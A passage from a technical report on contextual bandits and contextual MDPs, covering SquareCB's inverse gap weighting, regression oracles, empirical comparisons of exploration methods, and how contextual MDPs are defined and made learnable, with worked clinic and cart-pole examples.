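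With a million contexts, the optimistic learner loses 500,000 by the time it has seen them all. Over ten million rounds, the target for two arms and a million functions is only about 17,000. The exploration also isn't worth the loss. If function $i$ were true and contexts came up equally often, a learner who always used the good arm would lose only about ten rewards in total, because context $i$ would appear about ten times.

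A linear function can't change in one context and stay the same in all others, so a learner that assumes linear rewards can use what it saw in one context to predict rewards in others. If an optimistic learner has $d$ features, its predictions can be far off in only $d$ independent directions of feature space.

### SquareCB

SquareCB, the algorithm in *Beyond UCB*, explores without keeping track of which functions remain possible. In each round it asks a regression oracle for the predicted reward $\hat f(a)$ of every arm in the current context. Let $b$ be the arm with the highest prediction. Every other arm gets the probability

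$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\big(\hat f(b) - \hat f(a)\big)},$$

and arm $b$ gets what is left. SquareCB draws an arm from these probabilities, observes the reward, and passes it to the oracle. The name of the rule is *inverse gap weighting*, and Abe and Long proposed it in 1999 for linear problems.

If three arms have predicted rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 20, the second arm gets probability 1/(3 + 20 × 0.2) = 1/7, about 0.14. The third gets 1/(3 + 20 × 0.5) = 1/13, about 0.08, and the first gets the remaining 0.78. A larger $\gamma$ moves more probability to the first arm. An ε-greedy learner that explored equally often would give the second and third arms the same probability.

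If the predictions are right, exploration loses little reward. An arm that is worse by a gap $g$ reduces reward by $g/(K + \gamma g)$ per round on average, which is always less than $1/\gamma$. In the example, exploration loses about 0.07 per round and can lose at most 0.1.

If the predictions are wrong, the learner soon detects the error. Suppose the third arm actually pays 0.9. The learner then loses about 0.21 per round. But it tries the third arm once in 13 rounds, and each time the oracle's prediction is off by 0.7, so the expected squared error is 0.49/13, or about 0.038 per round. A good oracle for a class of a million functions makes a total squared error of about 14, up to constants, so the mistake can last only about 370 rounds.

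The same trade-off holds for any predictions and any true rewards. Up to constants, the regret of each round is at most

$$\frac{K}{\gamma} + \gamma \times (\text{expected squared error of the oracle}).$$

Let $E$ be the oracle's total squared error over all rounds. Summing over rounds gives a regret bound of order $KT/\gamma + \gamma E$, and the best choice, $\gamma = \sqrt{KT/E}$, makes this of order $\sqrt{KTE}$. For a finite class, $E$ is about $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, so the regret reaches the target of $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$. With the same oracle, ε-greedy has regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$, because it explores clearly bad arms as often as nearly optimal ones.

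SquareCB is practical because it separates the two jobs, so the exploration rule stays the same whether the oracle is a linear model or a neural network. According to Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, SquareCB is part of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning system, and Meta's Pearl library, and Uber, Adyen and Expedia have documented deployments of the algorithm or its exploration rule. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) reuses SquareCB unchanged as a component for problems in which the learner must also respect a constraint.

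The guarantee weakens if realizability fails. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) extends SquareCB to this case. If the best function in the class differs from the truth by an average error of $\varepsilon$ over the contexts that actually occur, the extra regret is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, and the learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$. Earlier work had proved that extra regret of this kind is unavoidable for linear models with many arms. The term grows in proportion to $T$, so it eventually makes up most of the regret bound. With ten arms and ten million rounds, an error of 0.01 adds about 316,000 to the regret, more than eight times the target of 37,000.

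### Online and offline regression oracles

SquareCB needs an *online* regression oracle, which predicts a reward in each round, receives the actual reward, and adjusts. The oracle's total squared error must stay small for any sequence of contexts, even one chosen by an opponent. An *offline* regression oracle fits the best function to a stored dataset, as ordinary least-squares software does, and its guarantee covers only data drawn independently from one distribution.

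The online guarantee is stronger, and Foster and colleagues note that anyone with an online oracle can convert it into an offline one. Unlike the offline guarantee, the online one still holds if a website's readers change between morning and evening. An online oracle can also update from each new observation and then discard it. Offline oracles are easier to obtain, since they include most standard ways of fitting a model.

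When contexts are independent draws, an offline oracle is enough to achieve regret of the same order as with an online oracle. Simchi-Levi and Xu proved this for a version of SquareCB that refits its model only at the end of each epoch. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before, so ten million rounds need about two dozen fits. The proof is much harder than the original SquareCB proof because the learner's earlier choices determine which rewards are in the data.

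Levy and Mansour (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, extended the result to policy optimisation, a family of methods that improve a policy in small steps and that practitioners use widely in reinforcement learning. Theirs is the first such method with the optimal regret for general function classes and an offline oracle. Their algorithm works with losses, so lower is better, and handles a new context as follows:

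1. It starts with equal probabilities for all arms.
2. It goes back through all earlier rounds in order. For each one, it takes the loss that the oracle predicted at that time for each arm in the new context, and subtracts a bonus for uncertainty.
3. It multiplies each arm's probability by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
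4. When it reaches the present, it draws an arm from the resulting probabilities.

This algorithm is optimistic, but its bonus avoids the problem of the million contexts. The bonus for an arm depends on how often the earlier policies would have chosen that arm if the new context had appeared in every round so far, so even a completely new context can have small bonuses. LinUCB's bonus instead depends on the contexts the learner has actually seen.

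The method is slow because every round replays all earlier ones, so ten million rounds would require about $5 \times 10^{13}$ policy updates. Levy and Mansour present the method mainly as a theoretical result and tested it only on small datasets.

### How much does exploration matter in practice?

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, ran the largest comparison of these algorithms. They turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems. Each example's features were the context, the possible labels were the arms, and the learner found out only whether the label it picked was right. All the algorithms used linear models. They included ε-greedy; RegCB, an optimistic algorithm that generalises LinUCB to other function classes; Cover-NU, a practical variant of ILOVETOCONBANDITS; bagging, which trains several models on random resamples of the data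 and picks arms according to how many models favour them; and a greedy learner, which always picks the arm with the best prediction.

Greedy did far better than its worst-case theory suggests. For each rival, the table gives the number of datasets on which Greedy was significantly better minus the number on which it was significantly worse. The first two columns cover 330 datasets that were not used to choose the algorithms' settings. These columns differ only in whether the learner codes right and wrong results as −1 and 0 or as 0 and 1. The last column covers 530 datasets, with the best settings for each dataset chosen in hindsight.

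| Greedy compared with | Standard settings, −1/0 coding | Standard settings, 0/1 coding | Best settings, −1/0 coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 |
| Bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 |
| ε-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 |

With standard settings and the −1/0 coding, greedy came a close second to RegCB. It fell behind when every algorithm used its best settings, partly because greedy has the fewest settings to choose from. The coding mattered about as much as the algorithm. With tuned settings, the −1/0 version of greedy was significantly better than the 0/1 version on 136 datasets and significantly worse on 42.

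Greedy's good results don't seem to come only from easy datasets. Of the 525 single-label datasets, 404 have just two labels, so a wrong guess reveals the right answer. But greedy also did well on the 89 held-out datasets with three or more labels, where it was 22 ahead of bagging and 18 ahead of ε-greedy, and only 5 behind RegCB and 6 behind Cover-NU.

A more likely explanation is that varied contexts lead a greedy learner to try different arms without deliberate exploration, which is also why Woodroofe's myopic rule worked. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reports a theoretical result consistent with this. A greedy learner can have regret proportional to $T$ on a carefully built linear problem, but slight random changes to that problem are enough to make its regret grow more slowly.

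*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) tests an algorithm called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and begins to explore only if its estimates aren't converging. On a dataset of warfarin doses, plain greedy did best and Greedy-First came second, though the exploring algorithms would have overtaken greedy with enough more patients.

Later comparisons have not established which algorithm is best. Levy and Mansour compared their own algorithm with RegCB, SquareCB and two relatives of SquareCB on 18 of the smaller datasets, using ten random orderings of each, and found no significant evidence that any one was better than the others. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) considers problems where the learner picks several items at once, as a search engine does. On two public ranking datasets, an extension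 of SquareCB got more reward than LinUCB and ε-greedy, while an older version of SquareCB that learned only from the total reward of each selection got less than both.

Exploration also produces data for estimating how a different policy would have done, a benefit these scores don't measure. A greedy learner's records contain nothing about the arms it passed over, so nobody can use them for this purpose. Bietti and colleagues found that ε-greedy, one of the weakest algorithms in their comparison, left the best records for it. Some companies therefore make a small share of their choices at random. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a system that uses LinUCB to choose among five push messages and picks one uniformly at random 10% of the time. The researchers then used the data from the random choices to test other ways of defining the reward.

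Live tests usually compare a bandit with whatever the company used before. In *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), LinUCB ordered the rows of products on a busy shopping page. The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of the traffic, half of which saw a fixed order based on rules instead. LinUCB got more clicks on both platforms tested. This is good evidence for adapting the order to the situation, but the test didn't include a greedy version, so it can't show whether LinUCB's exploration bonus helped.

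*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a larger deployment at Dream11, a fantasy-sports company, which extended its system to all users in May 2025. The system arranges user contexts in a hierarchy where narrow groups inherit the rewards observed in broader ones, so a group with few users can start with data from similar people.

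## What is a contextual MDP, and how can one describe infinitely many MDPs?

A bandit round ends after one choice, so a context only has to indicate which arm is best. A clinic that follows each patient through twelve visits also has to account for how differently patients' conditions can change from one visit to the next. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* that modeling every patient as a separate MDP leaves the clinic too little data on each one, while pooling all the records gives it plenty of data, most of which may be irrelevant to the patient it is treating. A contextual MDP keeps the patients' MDPs separate but treats them as one family, indexed by something the clinic can measure at the start, such as laboratory results or medical history.

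### Two definitions

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the model. They define it as a tuple $(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M})$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contexts, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The last item, $\mathcal{M}$, is a function that takes a context $c$ and returns an MDP:

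$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \left(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P^c, R^c, d^c\right).$$

The transition probabilities $P^c$, the rewards $R^c$ and the distribution of starting states $d^c$ may all depend on the context. The states and actions are the same in every context.

The two-visit clinic from the start of the report becomes a contextual MDP if patients respond differently to the drug. Suppose half respond well and half poorly, and a blood test shows which kind each patient is. As before, controlled pressure at a visit earns 1, the drug costs 0.2, and everyone arrives with high pressure.

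| | Responders | Non-responders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of controlled pressure next time, with the drug | 80% | 25% |
| Chance of controlled pressure next time, without it | 10% | 10% |
| Value of giving the drug at the first visit | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Value of never giving it | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Here $\mathcal{M}$ has two possible inputs and two outputs. The clinic should treat responders and leave the others alone.

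In the setting Modi and colleagues study, the agent observes a context in each episode, chooses a policy using that context and its earlier episodes, and then runs the policy in the corresponding MDP. The contexts can arrive in any order, as in Foster and Rakhlin's work on bandits.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a later form of the definition, which makes the context part of the state. The full state is a pair $(s, c)$. An episode begins with a draw of $c$ from a probability distribution $p(c)$ and then a draw of the starting state for that context. From then on, the context cannot change:

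$$P\big((s', c') \mid (s, c), a\big) = \begin{cases} P^c(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } c' = c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The clinic now has four full states, because a patient's pressure is either high or controlled and the patient is either a responder or a non-responder. Treatment can move a patient from high to controlled pressure, but it can't turn a non-responder into a responder.

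Kirk and colleagues call $p(c)$ the *context distribution* and the MDP obtained by fixing the context at one value a *context-MDP*. The clinic has two context-MDPs, each with probability one half. For a given context distribution, the two definitions describe the same family. The second also specifies what the agent observes, so it covers agents that don't see the context, the case Hallak and colleagues focused on. In the examples below, the agent sees the context unless stated otherwise.

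A context need not change everything about the MDP. In the clinic it changes only the transition probabilities. In an example from *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022), it changes only the reward. An agent crosses an empty grid towards a goal, and moving the goal from the agent's right to its left changes which steps earn a reward but not which square each step leads to. The paper's benchmark library, CARL, adds contexts to well-known reinforcement learning problems. Of its 145 context variables, 99% affect the transitions and only 4% affect the reward.

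All contexts must share the same state space, but different states can occur in different contexts. If two mazes have different rooms, the designer can use the set of all rooms in either maze as the state space. Some states then never occur in some contexts.

### One equation for every pole length

Cart-pole, a standard test problem, shows how a family of MDPs can be infinite. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. In the version in *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 100 steps have passed.

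The laws of mechanics give the transitions. If $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\dot\theta$ its rate of rotation and $F$ the force of the push, the angular acceleration is

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g \sin\theta - \cos\theta \cdot \dfrac{F + m_p \ell\, \dot\theta^2 \sin\theta}{m_c + m_p}}{\ell \left( \dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m_p \cos^2\theta}{m_c + m_p} \right)}.$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $m_c$ and $m_p$ are the masses of the cart and the pole, and $\ell$ is the distance from the hinge to the middle of the pole, which the usual software stores as the pole's length. A similar equation gives the acceleration of the cart.

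Now fix every constant except $\ell$. Each value of $\ell$ turns the equations into one complete MDP. Suppose that the cart weighs 1 kg and the pole 0.1 kg, that both are at rest, and that the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right. The agent pushes the cart to the right with a force of 10 newtons. One step later, a fiftieth of a second, the pole is swinging back to the left at a speed that depends on its length:

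| Length $\ell$ | Rate of rotation after one step |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 radians per second |
| 0.50 | 0.28 radians per second |
| 0.75 | 0.18 radians per second |

The same state and action led to a different next state in each of the three cases, so these are three different MDPs. Benjamins and colleagues drew lengths from the interval between 0.25 and 0.75. This interval contains uncountably many numbers, so even an infinitely long list could not include them all, and each number gives its own MDP. The description is still short because it needs only one set of equations with one free number, plus the range of that number. In the same way, $y = 2x + c$ describes infinitely many parallel lines.

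No program will ever run all of these MDPs. Benjamins and colleagues trained their agents on 64 sampled lengths, but the contextual MDP also specifies what would happen at any other length.

Differences in pole length matter to an agent. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, chose pole length for their main experiments because very short and very long poles are both hard to balance, in different ways. With gravity or the force of the push, usually only one extreme is difficult. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that strategies learned at one length work less well at very different lengths.

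A context can also contain several numbers. *Stepsize Learning* draws the pole's length from the range 0.5 to 1.5 metres and its mass from the range 0.1 to 2 kg, so each context is a point in a rectangle.

The same construction works for patients. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, model advanced prostate cancer with one equation for the growth of cells that respond to a drug and another for cells that resist it. The two kinds of cell compete, so killing all the responsive ones lets the resistant ones take over. Every 28 days, for up to 65 decisions, the agent decides whether to give the drug until the next decision. The state is the current number of cells of each kind. The context is four numbers that describe the patient: how many cells of each kind the tumour starts with, how strongly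 the kinds compete, and how fast they grow. The equations are the same for every patient, and only these four numbers differ.

### Game levels from seeds

A context does not have to be a physical quantity. Kirk and colleagues give the example of Procgen, a collection of video games with program-generated levels. Each game is one contextual MDP. The context is a *seed*, a whole number that starts the program's random number generator and fixes the level. The level generator serves as $\mathcal{M}$, taking a seed and producing a playable level. The context distribution gives every seed the same probability, though designers usually train agents on only 200 seeds so that they can test the agents on unseen levels.

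Pole length $\ell$ enters the equation smoothly, so a pole of length 0.50 behaves almost exactly like one of length 0.51. In contrast, the levels generated from seeds 41 and 42 may have no more in common than those from seeds 41 and 9,000. Benjamins and colleagues note that a seed contains no meaningful information about the level it produces.

Both are valid contexts, because the definition of a contextual MDP only requires a rule for generating MDPs. The MDPs need not resemble one another. Suppose someone numbers a row of cart-poles 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to swap its left and right buttons. This is a contextual MDP with the number as the context, but an agent that has mastered the first thousand cart-poles still cannot predict whether the next one's buttons are swapped.

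Kirk and colleagues assume no shared structure between context-MDPs, and point out that one can easily design families in which an agent can't generalise to new contexts without strong prior knowledge of them. So although it is easy to describe infinitely many MDPs, learning to act in them requires a further assumption, such as Modi and colleagues' requirement that similar contexts have similar transition probabilities and rewards.

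The definition is also loose because a seed could fix every chance event in an ordinary MDP, such as each dice roll in a board game. Any MDP with random transitions would then become a family of MDPs without randomness, one for each seed. Kirk and colleagues choose not to treat such cases as contextual, since nobody outside a simulation can fix the dice in advance.

### Average and worst-case objectives

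A policy in a contextual MDP has a separate value in each context, so the designer must decide how to combine them. Write $V_c(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Kirk and colleagues use the average over the context distribution, which is the most common choice:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[V_c(\pi)\right].$$

The alternative is to judge a policy by the context in which it does worst:

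$$J_{\min}(\pi) = \min_{c \in \Xi} V_c(\pi),$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of contexts that the designer wants to guard against. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, use this objective as their starting point and call the resulting model a robust contextual MDP.

The average and worst-case objectives can lead to opposite policies. Suppose the clinic's blood test is unavailable, so the clinic must treat all patients alike. Giving everyone the drug at the first visit has an average value of (0.60 + 0.05)/2 = 0.325, and giving it to nobody has an average value of 0.10, so treating everyone is better under the average objective. The worst-case value is 0.05 if everyone gets the drug and 0.10 if nobody does, so treating nobody is better under the worst-case objective. Compared with treating everyone, treating nobody lowers the value for each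 responder by 0.50 and raises it for each non-responder by 0.05.

Worst-case policies tend to be cautious in this way. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues warn that a policy built for a large set of contexts may do poorly in all of them, while a small set may leave out the context the agent meets. In one of their examples, a robot must put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes any size. A robot that has to succeed with every peg would always use the farther box, even for small pegs.

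They therefore use a compromise called *conditional value-at-risk*, which averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of contexts. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. In the clinic without a blood test, giving everyone the drug becomes the better policy once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55.

A policy can sometimes be made robust with little loss of performance. Xie, Wang and colleagues trained one policy for their cancer model as originally fitted, and another to withstand adversarial changes in the disease parameters. In simulated patients, the second policy did nearly as well as the first under the fitted model, and much better when the parameters shifted.

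The two objectives no longer conflict if the agent sees the context and can choose a separate policy for each one. The clinic with a blood test treats only responders. Its average value is 0.35 and its worst-case value is 0.10, and no policy does better on either measure. Benjamins and colleagues call a policy optimal only if it is the best possible in every context, and they show that such a policy is guaranteed to exist only if it receives the context as input. In practice, even a context-aware policy may have to compromise, because one neural network of limited size must handle all the contexts.

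### Special cases

The contextual MDP includes the three models from the earlier parts of the report:

| Contexts | States and steps in each context | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One | Many states, many steps | Ordinary MDP |
| Many | One state, one step | Contextual bandit |
| One | One state, one step | Multi-armed bandit |
| Many | Many states, many steps | Contextual MDP in general |

Regret reduces in the same way. If episode $t$ has context $c_t$ and the agent uses policy $\pi_t$, its regret over $T$ episodes is

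$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ V_{c_t}(\pi^*_{c_t}) - V_{c_t}(\pi_t) \Big],$$

where $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for context $c$. With one context, this is the regret of an ordinary MDP. With one state and one step, a policy just picks an arm $a$, its value is the average reward $\mu(c_t, a)$, and the formula becomes the regret of a contextual bandit.

A family with one state and many steps is also a bandit problem. Actions can't change the state, so each episode is a series of bandit rounds with the same context.

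### Is it just a bigger MDP?

Readers who know ordinary reinforcement learning will probably object that the contextual MDP adds nothing new. Since Kirk and colleagues' definition already puts the context in the state, they may ask why we can't just call the result an MDP and use the usual algorithms.

If the agent sees the context, a contextual MDP can be merged into a single MDP whose states are the pairs $(s, c)$. Each pair contains everything that affects what happens next, so the merged problem satisfies the Markov assumption. A policy for the merged problem picks an action for each pair, as a context-aware policy does. Its value is the average of its values in the separate contexts, so the best policy is also the same. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a contextual MDP as a specific type of MDP. If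 the agent doesn't see the context, the merged problem is a partially observable MDP.

Merging the contexts into one MDP makes the problem larger. With 100 states and 1,000 contexts, the merged MDP has 100,000 states. These form 1,000 blocks of 100 states, with no transitions between blocks because the context never changes during an episode. With two actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 100,000 × 2 × 100,000 entries, or 20 billion, and all but 20 million of them are zero. A learner that knows about the blocks can skip the zeros, but it still has to estimate 20 million probabilities, compared with 20,000 for a single context.

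Hallak and colleagues made this objection to merging in their original paper. Their example is blood sugar in diabetes patients, which depends heavily on age and gender. They argue that adding these fixed facts to the state creates disconnected chains of states and reduces the model's ability to generalise. They prefer a separate transition table for each context. When there are only a few contexts and they are visible, they say, one can learn one model per context.

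Separate tables remove the zeros, but they don't help the learner generalise either. Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* that the number of contexts affects regret in both approaches. After merging, the number of states depends on the number of contexts, so the regret bound does too. If the agent learns a separate MDP for each context, its regret grows in proportion to the number of contexts.

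For ordinary MDPs, the best regret bounds grow with the square root of the number of states. Merging 1,000 unrelated contexts multiplies the number of states by 1,000 and therefore the bound by about 32. To bring the average regret per episode back to its old level, the agent needs 1,000 times as many episodes, which agrees with the proportional growth that Levy and colleagues describe. If the total number of episodes is fixed, the bound grows only with the square root of the number of contexts, as it did for separate bandits.

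If cart-pole's pole length is drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance that two episodes have the same pole length is zero, so every episode takes place in a block that the agent has never visited. An agent that keeps a separate table for each block therefore learns nothing it can reuse, however many episodes it trains on.

Hallak and colleagues' objection is correct for tables, but merging the context into the state does not destroy any information. Cart-pole's state consists of four continuous numbers, and no agent sees exactly the same four twice. Agents therefore fit a function, usually a neural network, that gives similar outputs for similar states. The pole length can be a fifth input to the same network, which may then learn to interpolate between lengths just as it does between angles. Researchers commonly supply a context this way. A learner loses the ability to generalise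 when it treats $(s, c)$ as an arbitrary label and ignores that the same $s$ occurs in every context. Levy and colleagues avoid the dependence on the number of contexts by assuming realizability for the losses, as in the bandit results, and also for the transition probabilities.

Within an episode, a contextual MDP is therefore an ordinary MDP, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can run unchanged on the merged problem.

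In an ordinary MDP, an agent can often explore a rarely visited state by choosing actions that lead to it, but in a contextual MDP, no sequence of actions leads from one context to another. Weltevrede and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's actions can never take it outside the set of states reachable from its starting states. A clinic that has seen few patients with kidney disease can't bring in more of them through its choice of treatments. It has to wait for them to arrive, or use what it learned from other patients.

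Unlike an ordinary MDP, a contextual MDP has a set of contexts that researchers can vary. Kirk and colleagues show that restricting a contextual MDP to some of its contexts, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, yields another contextual MDP. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some contexts and test it on others.

### Other uses of the term

Authors use "context" in several ways, and results for one kind often don't carry over to another.

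| Term | What the context or parameter is | During an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual MDP | A variable that selects one MDP from a family | Fixed |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | An unseen variable that affects the transitions | Fixed |
| Exogenous contextual MDP | An outside event that the agent sees before acting | New at every step |
| Contextual decision process | Whatever the agent observes, or its whole history | Changes at every step, partly because of the agent's actions |

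Some papers, including *MATE* (2026), use "contextual MDP" only for the case in which the agent cannot see the context. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term more broadly and divides the literature into three classes of problem: finitely many visible contexts, a continuous range of visible contexts, and hidden contexts.

*Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which a new, independent context arrives at every step. In Tetris, for example, the state is the board and the context is the next piece to place. The amount of data its methods need doesn't depend on the number of contexts, even without assuming that the contexts are similar.

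This is possible because the current piece gives no information about later ones. To judge a move, the agent only needs to know how good the resulting board is on average over all the pieces that might come next. With 100 boards and 1,000 pieces, it needs 100 averages instead of 100,000 values. Averaging fails if the context is fixed for the whole episode, because a board that is good for one context may be bad for another.

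Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced the term "contextual decision process" in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016). Their context is the information on which the agent bases its current action. In an ordinary MDP, it is the state together with the step number. In an Atari game, it may be the last four frames. Jiang and colleagues note that Hallak and colleagues use "context" differently, and they compare their own contexts to state features. In this report, their contexts are called observations.

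Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not depend directly on the number of contexts, but it does not solve the problem of the 1,000 blocks. It depends on the Bellman rank, which for an MDP with a table of values is at most the rank of the transition matrix. The merged MDP's transition matrix has 1,000 separate blocks, so its rank is at least 1,000, and this upper bound on the Bellman rank grows with the number of contexts.

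Many papers abbreviate "contextual MDP" as "CMDP", but this is also the usual abbreviation for constrained MDPs, in which the agent must keep some quantity, such as energy use or the risk of a collision, below a limit.

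## What makes a contextual MDP learnable when there are too many contexts to try?

When nearly every episode brings a new context, an agent can do well only if what it learned in earlier contexts applies to the new one. Since the MDPs in a family can differ in any way, learning methods assume something about how they are related. Stronger assumptions allow faster learning but fit fewer real problems.

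### Unrelated contexts

An agent's regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes when the MDPs are unrelated and there are more equally likely contexts than episodes (Levy, Cassel and colleagues, 2024, *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs*).

Modi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of *suboptimal episodes* by building such a case. An episode is suboptimal if the average reward per step of the agent's policy is more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ below the best policy's. They built the case from an MDP that Dann and Brunskill designed in 2015 to be hard to learn. An episode goes as follows.

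1. Whatever the agent does first, it moves to one of $n$ states, each equally likely.
2. It picks one of $A$ actions there, and ends up in a good state or a bad one.
3. It stays there until the episode ends, earning 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad one.

Each of the $n$ states contains a bandit problem. A reference action leads to the good state with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon'/2$, for some small $\varepsilon'$. At most one other action does so with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon'$, and the rest do so with probability $1/2$. The agent has to find the better action, if there is one.

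Suppose that $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1 and there are ten such states with five actions each. Distinguishing a probability of 0.60 from 0.55 takes roughly 400 tries. Each episode allows one try of one action in one state, so testing the four unfamiliar actions in all ten states takes about 16,000 episodes. In general, the number of suboptimal episodes grows at least as fast as $SA/\varepsilon^2$, where $S$ is the number of states.

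Modi and colleagues place a separate copy of this MDP at each of many contexts and choose independently which actions are better in each copy. The agent meets the contexts in rotation. It learns nothing about the thousandth copy from solving the other 999, so 1,000 contexts take about 16 million episodes. The lower bound for $N$ contexts is $N$ times the bound for one.

### Similar MDPs in nearby contexts

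Suppose that contexts are points in space and that nearby contexts have similar MDPs. Modi and colleagues call a contextual MDP *smooth* if, for every state and action and any two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$\big\| P^{c_1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - P^{c_2}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\|_1 \le L_p\, \phi(c_1, c_2), \qquad \big| r^{c_1}(s,a) - r^{c_2}(s,a) \big| \le L_r\, \phi(c_1, c_2).$$

Here $\phi$ is the distance between contexts, $r^c$ is the average reward, and $L_p$ and $L_r$ are constants that the agent knows. The left-hand side adds up the differences between the two sets of transition probabilities. If $L_p$ is 1 and two patients are 0.1 apart, a drug's chance of controlling their blood pressure can differ by at most five percentage points. Pole length in cart-pole plausibly fits this assumption, but the seeds that generate game levels do not.

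The Cover-Rmax algorithm covers the context space with balls of equal radius and treats all contexts in one ball as a single MDP, pooling the counts from all episodes in that ball. A state-action pair stays "unknown" until the agent has tried it a set number of times, and the algorithm plans as though unknown pairs gave the highest possible reward. The resulting policy either gets nearly as much reward as the best one or has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair, where the agent collects the data it lacks.

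When the context is a single number, such as a pole length between 0.25 and 0.75, ten balls of radius 0.025 are enough to cover it. With $d$ numbers in the context, covering the space takes on the order of $1/r^d$ balls of radius $r$. For five numbers and a radius of 0.1, that is 100,000 balls, and the agent has to learn an MDP in each of them.

The guarantee also requires much smaller balls than that, with a radius of at most $\varepsilon/(8HL_p)$, so that the differences within a ball, summed over the $H$ steps of an episode, stay below the tolerance. For a clinic with twelve visits, a tolerance of 0.1 and $L_p = 1$, the radius is about 0.001, and covering five-dimensional contexts takes around 800 trillion balls. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of balls by 32 and the bound on suboptimal episodes by 256.

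No algorithm that assumes only smoothness can avoid this growth, because a smooth family can contain many copies of the hard MDP, and the agent has to learn each one separately. The copies' transition probabilities differ only slightly, so smoothness allows the better actions to be chosen independently at any two contexts that are at least $8\varepsilon'$ apart. The advantage of the better action shrinks with distance from each of these contexts and disappears within $2\varepsilon'$. With $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the copies must be at least 0.08 apart, so thirteen fit along a line of length 1 and about 371,000 fit in a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

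### Mixtures of a few MDPs

Learning becomes much faster if data from one context are useful in every other context, however distant. Modi and colleagues get this by assuming that each MDP is a weighted mix of $d$ base MDPs and that the context is the list of weights:

$$P^c(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\, P_i(s' \mid s,a).$$

The average rewards mix in the same way. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, since otherwise the mixture might not give valid probabilities. In medicine, each base could be a typical way of responding to treatment, and each patient a blend of them.

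Suppose the bases are the responders and non-responders from the two-visit clinic, for whom the drug controls blood pressure with probability 0.80 and 0.25 respectively. A patient whose weights are 0.9 and 0.1 then has a probability of 0.745, and one whose weights are 0.3 and 0.7 has a probability of 0.415. If the clinic has estimated these two probabilities from enough patients with each set of weights, it can solve two equations for the two bases and predict the result for any other blend, without ever treating a pure responder.

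The agent estimates the bases by linear regression. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, it records the context and, for every possible next state, a 1 if that state followed and a 0 if not. For a given context, the expected value of each 0 or 1 is the mixed probability of that next state, so the regression coefficients are estimates of the bases' transition probabilities. With 100 states, two actions and five bases, there are 100,000 of these probabilities to estimate, however many contexts exist.

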